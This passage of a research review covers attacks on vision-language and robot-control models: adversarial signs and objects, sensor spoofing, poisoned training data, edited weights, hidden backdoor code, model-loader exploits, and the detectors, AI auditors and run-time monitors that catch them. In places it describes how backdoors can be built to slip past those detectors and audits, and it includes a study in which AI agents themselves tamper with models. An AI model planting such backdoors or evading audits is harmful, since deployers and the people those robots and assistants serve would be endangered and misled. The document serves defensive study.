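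They then printed the ball and placed it near a real two-armed robot. Across five tasks, π0's success rate fell from 60.2% to 28.4%, and RDT's from 43.2% to 17.6%. The researchers report no test with a plain ball of the same size, so the extra object on the table may explain some of the drop. The ball reduced π0's performance far more than Lu and colleagues' patch did. A likely reason is that the attackers could query π0 while designing the ball, though the tasks also differed.

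Both studies measure task failure, where the arm misses the bottle or never completes the task, but the attacker doesn't choose where the arm goes. Lu and colleagues compared their patch with an earlier attack that includes targeted versions, and they scored those by task failure too. Liu and colleagues also describe FreezeVLA, an attack that makes a VLA stop acting. A failed grasp may only waste time, but an arm that swings unpredictably or freezes during an urgent task could hurt someone.

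### False signals from the sensors

A sign leaves the camera working normally, but an attacker can also interfere with a sensor directly by feeding it a false signal (spoofing) or drowning out the real one (jamming). Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Embodied AI* that such attacks can cause navigation failures or shut a system down. They describe one attack that intercepts camera data before the robot's operating system processes it. Burbano and colleagues cite another that inserts false points into the data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. These points could make a vehicle brake for an obstacle that isn't there.

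Most of the camera attacks that Li and colleagues list targeted older systems that detect or track objects. These attacks show that outsiders can corrupt what a robot receives, but not how a VLM would plan from the corrupted image. Liu and colleagues name one study of physical sensor attacks on VLAs, *Phantom Menace*, and note that real-world testing still lags behind digital testing.

An attacker who controlled the camera connection would also find hidden pixel changes more practical, because they could alter every pixel without having to allow for angle or lighting. Chang, Xue and colleagues tested such changes on an image-editing agent. With access to the weights of its Qwen model, they made it follow misleading goals 94.2% of the time. Their three-call defence, which was very effective against written text, reduced this only to 56.2%, while simple image compression reduced it to 3.6%.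 The same changes almost never worked on GPT-4o.

### What limits the harm?

A physical attack has to keep working as the robot moves. Burbano and colleagues varied the lighting and the positions of the obstacle and the sign in their vehicle test, and the altitude and viewing angle in the simulated flight. GPT-4o still followed most of the signs. The researchers think it followed them more often than InternVL because it reads text better. If they are right, attackers will be able to use smaller or more distant signs as models' vision improves.

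The patterned ball's effect depended more on its position. When all three cameras could see it, average success fell by 31 to 40 percentage points, compared with 14 to 19 when only one could. Larger balls worked less well because they often extended beyond the camera's view. These tests took place around a table, and the vehicle test used a small robot indoors, so they are weak evidence of how a full-sized car would respond when approaching a sign at speed.

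Mechanical limits can reduce the damage after an attack has fooled the model. A robot moving at speed *v* travels a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

before it stops, where *t* is the delay before braking and *a* is the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.75 metres to stop. At 2 metres per second it needs 2 metres. The energy of an impact also grows with the square of the speed, so halving the speed limit cuts it to a quarter.

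A collision sensor that can cut the motor's power would probably have stopped the small vehicle from hitting the obstacle, whatever was written on the sign. The sensor has to be independent of the camera and the model, or one attack could defeat both safeguards. But it can't detect every kind of harm. A robot arm has to touch objects to do its job, and a drone following the wrong car may never come close to hitting anything. An emergency stop needs someone to notice the problem in time, and a drone can't safely switch off its motors in the air.

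The success rates in these studies don't measure how much harm such limits would prevent. Samarakoon and colleagues scored written plans, Burbano and colleagues scored the real vehicle's commands, and Yang, Liu and colleagues counted failed tasks on their real robot. Liu and colleagues observe that many attacks using typed commands fail because the robot can't reach the target or collision constraints stop it. Attacks using signs may fail for the same reasons, and a success rate based on the vehicle's commands would then overstate the physical danger. Liu and colleagues also warn that checking one movement at a time can miss a slow drift that becomes dangerous over many steps.

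Liu and colleagues describe an attack, Semantic Denial of Service, that uses a robot's safety rules to make it repeatedly stop or refuse to act. For a warehouse robot, this may mean a late parcel, but if a robot is carrying medicine, the delay could harm the patient.

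## How can a model be altered before anyone deploys it?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker gave a misleading image to an unaltered model. If someone has altered the model beforehand, an image that would not affect the original can control the altered copy.

### From training data to product

Suppose a retailer wants an assistant that answers questions about product photographs. It searches Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models, and finds a well-known VLM that a stranger has adapted for shopping. It pays a training service to fine-tune the model, or continue its training on a small set of new examples, and then builds the result into an app. The table shows who could have altered the assistant along the way.

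| Stage | What could change | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | Pictures, captions, answers | Data suppliers, labelling contractors, people who post material that developers collect |
| Original training | Weights | The developer's staff, or an intruder |
| Official release | Weights and code | The developer, or someone who takes over its account |
| Adapted copy on a hub | Any file | Whoever made or uploaded the copy |
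| Download and installation | Code | Authors of the software packages involved |
| Further fine-tuning | Weights and new training data | The training service and its suppliers |
| Finished product | Standing instructions, added components | The company that assembles the app, and its suppliers |

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* that the download may include code as well as weights. This code defines how the parts of the model fit together, and the standard loading software runs it if the user gives permission. Some models from Microsoft and Salesforce need the same permission, so the retailer has little reason to find the request suspicious.

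### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

A backdoor has to leave the model's behaviour on ordinary images unchanged and produce the attacker's chosen output on triggered ones. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a comparison of 12 ways to plant a backdoor, expresses both conditions as one training objective. In simplified form, it is

minimise *L*clean(θ) + λ*L*trigger(θ) over θ,

where θ stands for the model's weights. *L*clean is the average error on ordinary examples, and *L*trigger measures how far the model's answers to triggered examples are from the attacker's. An attacker who runs the training can choose λ, which sets the balance between the two. One who only supplies data can't, and has to rely on the number of triggered examples.

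The first term keeps the model's benchmark scores high. If one ordinary image in a million contains the trigger, a benchmark of 10,000 images has only a 1% chance of including one, and a single wrong answer would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points.

Some backdoored models would pass a test even if it included the trigger. In *Hidden Ads*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs to answer a question correctly and then add an advertising slogan. A benchmark that scores only the answer would not detect the slogan.

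### Poisoned training examples

Someone who supplies training data can plant a backdoor without access to the model. They add examples that pair images containing a trigger with the answer they want, and the model learns to associate the two when the developer trains it on that data.

In their June 2026 study of trigger leakage, Chang and colleagues measured how many poisoned examples it takes to make a trigger work. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, on 2,000 examples of questions about pictures. To poison an example, they added a trigger to the picture and replaced the correct answer with a fixed, irrelevant word. With 20 poisoned examples (1%), the triggers worked on at most 1.2% of test pictures. With 60 (3%), a small icon worked on 99.4% and a short written text on 98.6%. The model answered about 72% of ordinary questions correctly in both cases, so its accuracy on them did not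 reveal the change.

A computed pattern was much less useful as a trigger. At 3% poisoning it worked 79.8% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 27.2%, and the model gave the planted answer to 64.2% of pictures that had no trigger, so almost any benchmark would reveal a problem with the model.

The icon and text triggers instead suffered from the trigger leakage mentioned earlier. Near-copies of the icon almost always set off the backdoor, and two near-copies of the text did so 90.4% and 94.4% of the time. Chang and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that adding a near-copy to a picture shifted the language model's input vectors in almost the same direction as adding the real trigger. Heavier poisoning made the leakage worse. When half of the training examples were poisoned, texts nine character changes away from the trigger still set off the backdoor about 77% of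 the time.

Leakage, where near-copies of the trigger also set off the behaviour, is a risk for the attacker because a user may set it off by accident and report it, and a tester doesn't have to guess the exact trigger. Attackers can reduce leakage by training the model to respond normally to near-copies. In a test where two models wrote image-editing programs, this training cut the activation rate for texts one character away from one trigger from 76% to 4% in one model and 0% in the other, while the exact trigger still worked every time. The training helped less when the models wrote instructions for a robot. For one trigger, the rate on Qwen2.5-VL fell only from 80% to 72%, but the robot figures are rough because the dataset had just 100 examples.

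The kind of trigger matters as much as the number of poisoned examples. *BackdoorVLM* compares several kinds with about 1% of roughly 20,000 training examples poisoned. The table shows the percentage of times the trigger produced what the attacker wanted, first for LLaVA-1.5, then for Qwen2.5-VL.

| Trigger | Refuse to answer | Add the attacker's text | Ignore safety rules | Name the wrong thing | Describe a different picture |
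|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 100 / 99.9 | 100 / 100 | 99.7 / 100 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 98.4 / 99.0 |
| Small patch in the image | 0 / 5.2 | 0 / 0 | 32.3 / 37.2 | 17.1 / 19.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 |
| Pattern blended across the image | 97.3 / 64.3 | 93.5 / 29.9 | 95.4 / 69.0 | 70.2 / 36.3 | 93.8 / 72.2 |

The small patch was even less effective than it appears from these numbers, because LLaVA ignored its safety rules 26.1% of the time without it. But when the researchers raised the poisoned share to 5%, the same patch made LLaVA refuse 99.3% of the time. In these two studies, a small mark in an image became a reliable trigger somewhere between 1% and 5% poisoning.

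Models trained on triggers that combined typed text with a mark in the image mostly learned the text and ignored the mark. For refusals, the text alone worked almost every time and the mark alone never did. An attacker who can only place something in front of a camera therefore has a harder task than one who can also type.

Shadowcast, an earlier attack, uses subtly altered training images to make a model mistake one thing for another. It was designed to confuse similar things, but *BackdoorVLM* tested it with targets from different categories, and it scored 0%. That score is therefore a poor guide to how well the attack works for its intended purpose.

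The *Hidden Ads* attack needs no artificial trigger. The model adds an advertising slogan when a user asks for a recommendation and either the picture or the question concerns a subject the attacker chose, such as food. Because the user supplies the trigger, the attacker never has to give the model a picture.

Yao and colleagues score the attack with

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*),

where *R* is the share of triggered requests that received the slogan and *P* is the share of slogans that appeared where the attacker wanted them. With only 25 poisoned examples, about 1% of the training set, every slogan was in the right place (*P* = 1.00) and 61% of triggered requests received one, for an F1 of 0.76. With 100 examples it was 0.92. Since a 1% share did nothing in Chang and colleagues' experiment, the percentage alone doesn't determine whether a backdoor takes hold. The models, the triggers and the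 length of training all differed.

A company that controls only an app's standing instructions can try the same trick without training anything. On Qwen3-VL-8B, this reached an F1 of 0.78 for food, but accuracy fell from 64% to 50%. On two smaller models, F1 never exceeded 0.25.

The retailer's own fine-tuning may not erase such a backdoor. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned on 500 clean examples, F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.50 after one pass but climbed back to at least 0.83 with further training. One pass through 1,000 examples left F1 at 0.68 and cut the model's accuracy from 82% to 56%. The researchers suspect that the backdoor survived because none of the clean examples paired a triggered request with an ad-free answer.

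### Edited weights

Attackers who have a model's weights can train it themselves, with any objective they like, and upload the result. They don't need to slip examples into someone else's training data.

*IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attacks visual grounding, the task of locating an object that the user names. A computer-use agent relies on grounding to know where to click. The researchers trained a VLM together with a second network that turns an object's name into a faint pattern for a given picture. When the picture contains this pattern, the altered VLM locates the attacker's object instead of the user's. An attacker could choose a different target on every web page, such as a button that buys a membership.

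The attack succeeded in 35% to 68% of cases on photographs, depending on the model and dataset, and in 26% to 35% on web pages. Web pages can contain hundreds of possible targets, and choosing one at random succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. On unaltered pictures, the three models' accuracy fell by less than three percentage points.

This attack requires both a tampered model and an altered image. Li and colleagues tested whether the tampering was necessary by computing hidden pixel changes against two untampered models. On web pages, these changes succeeded only about 4% and 5% of the time. But the search ran for 50 steps, while stronger attacks on open models often run for thousands, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much the backdoor raises the success rate.

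### A compromised vision encoder

Developers often build a new VLM around a vision encoder that someone else has trained. An attacker who alters the encoder can make it convert any picture that contains a trigger into the vectors of a different picture. The language model then works normally but describes something that isn't there.

*BackdoorVLM* tests an attack that retrains only LLaVA's encoder, with a small patch as the trigger and 5% of the training examples poisoned. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time at making the model refuse, 85.6% at making it describe the attacker's picture, and 41.4% at replacing one concept with another inside an otherwise correct answer.

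The researchers altered and tested the encoder within a single VLM, so the test doesn't establish that the backdoor would work in other models built on the same encoder, which is when a shared encoder would be most dangerous. Fine-tuning may leave such a backdoor in place, because developers commonly keep the encoder fixed while they train the rest of the model. Checking only the encoder isn't enough, since Yao and colleagues put their backdoor entirely in the language model.

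### Hostile logic in the code

Briglia and colleagues, in their July 2026 study, left the learned weights alone and changed the code that defines the model. Their addition checks the user's text for a trigger word and adjusts the model's internal state if it finds one:

*h*′(*x*) = *h*(*x*) + *T*(*x*)*s*.

Here *h*(*x*) is the internal state at one layer, and *T*(*x*) is the result of the check, which is 1 if the trigger word is present and 0 if it isn't. *s* is a fixed vector that pushes the model towards a behaviour, such as refusing. Without the trigger, the added term is zero, so the model computes the same thing as the original and its benchmark scores stay the same. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the check, because training changes weights and the check has no weights.

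With the trigger present, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 100% of harmless requests and LLaVA-1.5 refused at least 98.7%. An attacker could also make both models call every harmful test image harmless. In an image-search system, the attack raised the share of top results showing women from 15.2% to 65.1%, but it also reduced the share of searches in which the correct image came first from 34.8% to 11.7%. Users might notice the poorer results even if they missed the bias.

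In the refusal test, the researchers inserted the trigger word "image" into every question. People often use that word when asking about pictures, which would soon expose a real backdoor, so an attacker would need a rarer trigger. Someone who controls only the picture also could not use this version, because the trigger was in the text. The same principle could apply to a trigger in the image, but the researchers didn't test one.

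Researchers tested whether fourteen machine-learning practitioners, ten of them PhD students, could find the added code. Each participant received a clean and an altered file for each of two models. In the first 15 minutes nobody raised a security concern, and most preferred the altered file for both models. The researchers then warned them about a possible backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One participant found it, in one of the two models. Twenty minutes is short for a security review, but the participants had an easier task than a deployer would, because they didn't have to search a whole software project for the right file.

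### Backdoors in robots and cars

*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes BadVLMDriver, an early example from driving. The attacker is the company that supplies the car's VLM, and the trigger is an everyday object. When a pedestrian held a red balloon, the altered model recommended sudden acceleration 92% of the time. The researchers made the poisoned training pictures with image-editing software, so they didn't have to stage any scenes on a road.

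The 92% refers only to the model's advice. In the systems Ni and colleagues have in mind, conventional planning software turns this advice into steering and speed, and that software might refuse to accelerate towards a person. They also report a false activation rate of 0.3%. If that rate applied to every image and a car consulted the model once a second, the model would give the dangerous advice about 11 times an hour with no trigger present. A manufacturer would probably notice this during test drives.

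*BadVLA* (2025) describes an attack on models that control a robot arm directly. The attacker first retrains the part that processes images so that pictures with a trigger produce very unusual vectors, then trains the rest of the model only on clean data. Because the rest never learns to handle those vectors, the arm moves incoherently when the trigger appears.

The researchers define the attack success rate as

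(1 − *s*₁/*b*₁) × (*s*₀/*b*₀), up to a maximum of 100%,

where *s* is the altered model's rate of completing tasks, *b* is the original's, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the trigger. In the weakest result, the original completed 96.7% of tasks either way, while the altered model completed 93.3% without the trigger and 5.0% with it. The formula gives 91.5%. Across three triggers and four groups of simulated tasks, the rate ranged from 91.5% to 100%.

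These numbers measure how well the attacker can make the arm fail at its task, not whether the attacker can choose where it goes, which this attack doesn't allow. The attacker also needs to control the training. Two simpler poisoning methods left a robot model unable to complete any tasks, with or without the trigger. Such a total failure may result from how the researchers set up the comparison, so it is weak evidence that data poisoning can't work on robots.

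A robot can also acquire a backdoor through an added component. *Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot whose planner sends a separate vision model messages listing the objects to find. The owner buys a third-party service that is supposed to make these messages more reliable. When the service detects a certain object in the camera image, it changes the message, for example by switching the order of two items, so the vision model locates the wrong one. In the more advanced version, the service is an ordinary VLM with hidden standing instructions, so the attacker does not need to alter its weights. Wang and colleagues tested the attack, called TrojanRobot, on real robot arms and in simulators, with 18 tasks and four VLMs.

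### How realistic is the attacker?

An attacker needs few resources to alter a model. Chang and colleagues needed 60 poisoned examples, and Yao and colleagues ran their experiments on one server with five graphics processors. Changing the code requires almost no computing.

Getting access to the training data or the training process is harder. A labelling contractor could slip 60 examples into a fine-tuning set of 2,000, but poisoning the same 3% of a much larger dataset would take thousands of examples. The attacks on grounding and robot arms require control of the training itself. An outsider can get that control by downloading a public model and retraining it, but then has to persuade someone to use the altered copy.

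Companies that take the official files from a major developer avoid this risk, though not tampering by the developer's own staff or data suppliers. Others do use strangers' versions. According to Briglia and colleagues, developers commonly trust third-party copies that promise faster performance or suit a particular field. The experiments begin after the victim has installed the altered model, so their success rates cover only the last factor in

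P(harm) = P(installed) × P(trigger appears | installed) × P(attack works | both).

If one company in 1,000 installed the model and the trigger reached a tenth of those companies, an attack that succeeds 99% of the time would harm about one company in 10,000.

Attackers can often misdirect an assistant without altering the model, by writing instructions on a web page. A backdoor is worth the effort when the model resists such instructions, when the image must not contain readable words, or when the attacker can profit from every user. *Hidden Ads* fits the last case particularly well, because each recommendation is a chance to advertise and the attacker has nothing more to do once the model is deployed.

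Someone who can run code on a company's computers has more direct options than a backdoor. Code that ships with a model could steal passwords as soon as the model loads, without waiting for a trigger. Researchers built all the backdoors described here. Briglia and colleagues cite a real incident, the compromise of LiteLLM, a software library that programs use to call language models. It shows that attackers do tamper with trusted AI software, but LiteLLM is not a model, so this isn't a case of hidden behaviour in a model. Deployers should therefore look for different things in the two cases, because a malware scanner can search a package for hostile code, but a backdoor in the weights contains no code.

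## Would inspecting the model reveal the alteration?

Inspection can reveal many alterations, but each method detects different evidence. The simplest check requires only the model's files and a trustworthy record of what they should contain. The deepest checks require access to the weights, and sometimes to the model's internal activity while it runs.

### Checking where the files came from

A deployer can check a downloaded file without running the model by computing its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with the hash the developer published. A match rules out tampering with the weights or code after release.

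A hash check is only as reliable as the published hash. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum supplied with a malicious file doesn't show that the model behaves well. Digital signatures help by tying the hash to a key that only the developer should hold, but they show who released a model, not how it behaves. A stranger can sign a backdoored model, perhaps under a name that resembles a well-known developer's. The developer's own signature is also valid if a data supplier poisoned the training set before release.

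Fine-tuned copies are harder to check because their weights are supposed to differ from the original's. A retailer that downloads a VLM fine-tuned for shopping has no official hash to compare it with, and has to find out whether the fine-tuning changed anything else in the model.

### Scanning for hostile code

Several machine-learning frameworks save models in Python's pickle format, and loading a pickle file can run code contained in it. Some frameworks therefore offer restricted loading modes, and Hugging Face scans uploads.

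*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes six previously unknown flaws in model loading. Three were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a deep-learning framework, and three were in Skops, a format for sharing scikit-learn models. Each let a model file run code of the attacker's choice on the computer that loaded it. Both formats describe the model in JSON, which stores data rather than programs, but the loader rebuilds working code from that description, so safety depends on how strictly the loader checks what it rebuilds. In one case, Keras silently ignored the safe setting when it loaded an older type of file.

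The developers have fixed all six flaws, but updates spread slowly. Versions of Keras from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases.

Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded their exploits and some test files to Hugging Face, with its permission. The table shows the verdicts of two commercial scanners and the label Hugging Face displayed.

| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Label shown |
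|---|---|---|---|
| Keras exploit 1 | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras exploit 2 | Suspicious | No result | None |
| Keras exploit 3 (older format) | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops exploit 1 | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops exploit 2 | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops exploit 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Keras model with custom code | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
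| Harmless Keras model without custom code | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Two working exploits were labeled "Safe" because no scanner supported their format. A third scanner, which looks for dangerous pickle files, missed one because the file had an unexpected extension.

These labels matter because people trust them. In a survey of 53 practitioners, average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the code turned safe mode on. The number of participants worried about hostile code fell from 44 to 8. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures may not apply to practitioners in general.

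The exploits target Keras and scikit-learn, and a VLM deployer may use neither. Deployers can also avoid much of this risk by loading a file that holds only weights. They then have to get the code that defines the model from somewhere else, and Briglia and colleagues hid their architectural backdoor in that kind of code.

### Testing behaviour

Anyone who can send a model images and read its answers can test its behaviour, but ordinary benchmarks seldom include the trigger. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) reports that, in text models that an AI system had altered, multiple-choice accuracy changed by 0.07 percentage points and scores on written answers changed by at most 1.7.

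Tests work better when the altered behaviour is always present. For example, some people edit open models to remove their refusals. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes an audit for this that combines the model's answers with measurements of its weights and internal activity. The audit identified 53 of 57 such models, but also flagged about 14% of 37 models with harmless edits.

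According to *HalluProbe* (2026), backdoor poisoning can also make a VLM more likely to mention the attacker's target when neither the target nor the trigger is present. The paper's method looks for hallucinations that concentrate on a few words, so the tester doesn't need to know the trigger.

Other methods look for signs of a backdoor in the answers to triggered images. Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, argue that earlier VLM backdoors were much easier to detect than their inventors claimed. They adapted two existing detectors to show this. The first, ONION-R, relies on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For each word *i* in an answer *s*, it computes

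*Fᵢ* = PPL(*s*) − PPL(*s* without word *i*).

A large positive value means the answer reads more naturally without the word, as happens when a backdoor has inserted a fixed phrase. ONION-R removes such words one by one. This cut the success rate of one published attack from 98.2% to 1.8% and of another from 93.2% to 2.9%.

The second detector, STRIP-P, blends a suspicious picture with several clean ones and compares the model's answers to the blends. The answers change from blend to blend if the picture is ordinary, but tend to stay the same if it contains a trigger. Against two other attacks, STRIP-P separated nearly all the triggered pictures from the clean ones.

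Tran and Nguyen then built a backdoor that evades both. When the trigger is present, their model answers a question the attacker chose in advance instead of the user's:

*f*\*(*x* with trigger, *q*) = *f*(*x*, *q*ₜ),

where *q* is the user's question and *q*ₜ the attacker's. A driving system asked for the closest object might name the second closest. The answer fits the picture and reads naturally, so ONION-R removed nothing. STRIP-P failed when the attacker's question called for the same type of answer as the user's, though it still worked when the types differed.

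This is good evidence that detectors built around fixed phrases are easy to evade, but the test covered only two detectors and three older VLM families. The attacker also gives up some control, because an answer that has to fit each picture can mislead a user but is a poor way to deliver an exact account number or command.

Neither detector can rule out an alteration before deployment, because both need an image that contains the trigger. They are more useful as filters once the model is in use.

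### Reconstructing the trigger

An inspector who doesn't have the trigger can try to reconstruct it, usually by using the model's gradients to search for a change to the input that produces suspicious behaviour. The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because near-copies often work too (trigger leakage).

The method is harder to apply to a VLM than to a classifier. A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so the inspector can search for a pattern that forces each one, but a VLM can write anything, so the inspector has to guess what the attacker wanted it to write. Finding a pattern that controls the model is also weak evidence of tampering by itself, because small pixel changes can control an untampered model too, as Bailey and colleagues showed. The inspector would have to show that the pattern is unusually small, or works on unusually many pictures, compared with what the same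 search finds in models known to be clean.

Inspecting the weights alone can reveal a text trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary without running the suspect model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two small text models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. But when the attacker arranged the changes to avoid the part of the model that the method examines, the method recovered the trigger in none of 16 cases, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Because the method ranks text tokens, it wouldn't directly reveal a trigger that is a pattern in an image.

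### Reading the weights

A deployer who has both the original model and a fine-tuned copy can examine the difference between them. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this on a text model with 270 million parameters. A script subtracts the old weights from the new ones and finds the main directions *u* in which fine-tuning changed the model's internal state. It then computes

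*s* = *Eu*,

where the matrix *E* has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the largest scores in *s*, positive or negative, are the ones that this change affects most. The script puts the most telling tokens on a single page, together with the results of a similar calculation on the model's last layer. Another AI model reads the page, along with a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, and decides whether it did anything else that could be dangerous.

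When a trigger phrase appeared, the main backdoor made the model write code that contacted the wrong internet address. The AI reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. It flagged none of the 12 models whose backdoor changed a single character of the address, and it missed all 48 backdoors in adapters, which are small added matrices that developers often train instead of the full model.

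Running the model worked better. The same AI reader flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters when it received a list of the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely on six ordinary tasks, none of which needed the trigger. The attacker's word had become more likely even when the model didn't write it, so a tester who sees the probabilities can notice a change that doesn't show in the answers.

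Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when few models have backdoors. Suppose that one fine-tuned model in 1,000 has one. With Bulut's rates for the weight-reading method, the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

(0.851 × 0.001) / (0.851 × 0.001 + 0.0219 × 0.999) ≈ 0.037,

or about one in 27. Someone would have to investigate the other 26 for nothing. Tanveer's scanner has this problem in an extreme form. It identified four of five backdoored models, but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

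### TrojanMaxxing and the AI auditor

The strongest result for VLMs comes from *TrojanMaxxing* (November 2026), in which Dabholkar and colleagues had AI agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, tamper with five small open VLMs. The agents changed less than 0.03% of each model's weights, for under $30 per model. The backdoors worked 93% to 100% of the time in models that screen images and 78% to 100% of the time in models that read documents.

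The researchers then gave an AI auditor read-only access to the weights. It couldn't run the model, see any images or compare the weights with those of the original model. It still flagged every tampered model and no clean ones. In the tampered models, it found a few layers with unusually large weights, signals routed through normally inactive parts of the network, and weights that pushed strongly towards particular output words, such as "Safe".

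An auditor that works without the original model or the trigger would be very useful, since deployers often have neither. But the published tables list only seven tampered models. Even if those were a random sample of such backdoors, the actual detection rate could be as low as 65%, at 95% confidence. The researchers do not report how many clean models they tested. If they used the five originals, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 45%.

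The attacking agents also had no reason to hide from the auditor. They had to preserve normal behaviour and make the trigger work reliably, but they did not have to make the weights look normal. An agent that knew about the audit could try to spread its changes more evenly or avoid large values. It is not known whether it could do so without weakening the backdoor, but Khilar's scan went from detecting 14 out of 14 to 0 out of 16 under similar pressure to evade detection. The researchers did not test the auditor on backdoors planted through poisoned training data, which may leave different traces. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, 10 of 17 edits that spread across many weights changed the overall size of every weight matrix by less than 1%.

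Bulut cites a study that provides some evidence on false alarms from a larger set of clean models. It used two AI auditors that could run text models as well as read their weights. One auditor flagged two of 103 unedited models. The other flagged one but reached no verdict on the remaining 102, so its low count is weak evidence that it rarely raises false alarms. For now, an alarm from an AI auditor is a good reason to reject or investigate a model, but a clean verdict is only modest evidence that the model is safe.

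Dabholkar and colleagues also tested quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Some people use it as a defence because the rounding might destroy a delicate backdoor. One altered ShieldGemma 2 kept its backdoor fully intact at both 8 and 4 bits. The altered document reader PaliGemma kept a 96% backdoor success rate at 4 bits. At 8 bits it lost the backdoor, but it agreed with the quantised original on only 39% of clean images. Quantisation worked well in one case, when an altered QwenGuard lost its backdoor at 4 bits and still agreed with the original on 98% of clean images, though at 8 bits the same model produced almost no usable output.

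A deployer can't predict which of these outcomes will occur. But the failures could be a useful warning, because the untampered models kept working at both levels of precision. A copy that breaks down when the original doesn't has probably had its weights altered.

### Watching the model while it runs

If inspection before deployment misses a backdoor, it may still be visible inside the model when it activates. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that parts of a tampered text model focus on the trigger words and ignore the rest of the text.

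Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, apply this idea to robots. Their monitor computes a score *R*(*x*) for each camera image *x*, based on how the model's uncertainty about different parts of the image develops from layer to layer. It raises an alarm if

*R*(*x*) > τ,

where the threshold τ comes from a small number of runs known to be clean. The software then covers small regions of the image in turn, looking for one that brings the score back below τ. If it finds one, it fills the region in from its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the robot's model. If it doesn't, it reports a failure instead of continuing as normal.

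In simulation, Fu and colleagues tested the monitor against BadVLA and against INFUSE, an attack whose backdoor survives later fine-tuning on clean data. The monitor detected the trigger in 3,989 of 4,000 triggered runs and raised no alarms in 4,000 clean runs. Both triggers stopped the robot from completing any task without the defence, but with it, BadVLA's trigger reduced task success by an average of 7.0% and INFUSE's by an average of 2.2%.

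On a real robot arm controlled by a model with a BadVLA backdoor, the trigger cut successes to 1 in 30 attempts on each of two tasks. The defence raised that to 15 and 24, compared with 17 and 28 for the same model with no trigger in view.

BadVLA may be easy to detect, because it makes triggered images produce very unusual internal vectors. The monitor also caught INFUSE, which plants its backdoor differently, and this is better evidence that the method generalises. The method still relies on the trigger being compact. In the main tests, it could cover no more than about 6% of the image, so it could not repair a tint across the whole picture. Fu and colleagues make no claims about attackers who know the monitor and train their backdoor to avoid it. If a robot stops whenever repair fails, an attacker who only wants to stop it can also do so easily.

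The deployer needs access to the model's internal state at every step. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) points out that run-time defences also add computation to each query and leave the backdoor in place. It instead proposes removing the suspect directions from an adapter's weights, which only has to be done once.

### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

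In theory, yes, under certain assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves two results about classifiers. Let *f* be an honestly trained model and *f*\* a backdoored one, and let *D* be any test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a reasonable time,

|*P*(*D*(*f*) = 1) − *P*(*D*(*f*\*) = 1)|

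is so small that it makes no practical difference. Such a test does no better than guessing.

The first result covers inspectors who can only query the model. The attacker adds a digital signature check to the model, so the backdoor activates only when the input carries a valid signature. Without the secret key, finding such an input is as hard as forging a signature. This works for any classifier, but it doesn't hide the backdoor from someone who can look inside the model.

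The second result describes a backdoor hidden even from inspectors who see everything, including the weights and the training data. To plant it, the attacker secretly replaces the random numbers used in training with specially chosen ones. The proof assumes, like much of modern cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer. It applies to classifiers trained with suitable methods, so it doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a present-day VLM.

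A more recent theorem, from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), limits what attackers can do if they influence the model only through the labels of training examples. Suppose that *m* labelled examples are enough to teach the model which inputs contain the trigger. Then a defender with *m* examples of their own can run the same training process and learn the trigger rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the model, so the model never learns the backdoor. Experiments on four text models with seven to nine billion parameters were consistent with this.

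Kaneko's proof assumes the defender has the weights and, more importantly, inputs already labelled as triggered or not. A deployer checking a new model rarely has such inputs, although some may turn up after an attack. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting whether a backdoor exists. It doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly or control the randomness of training.

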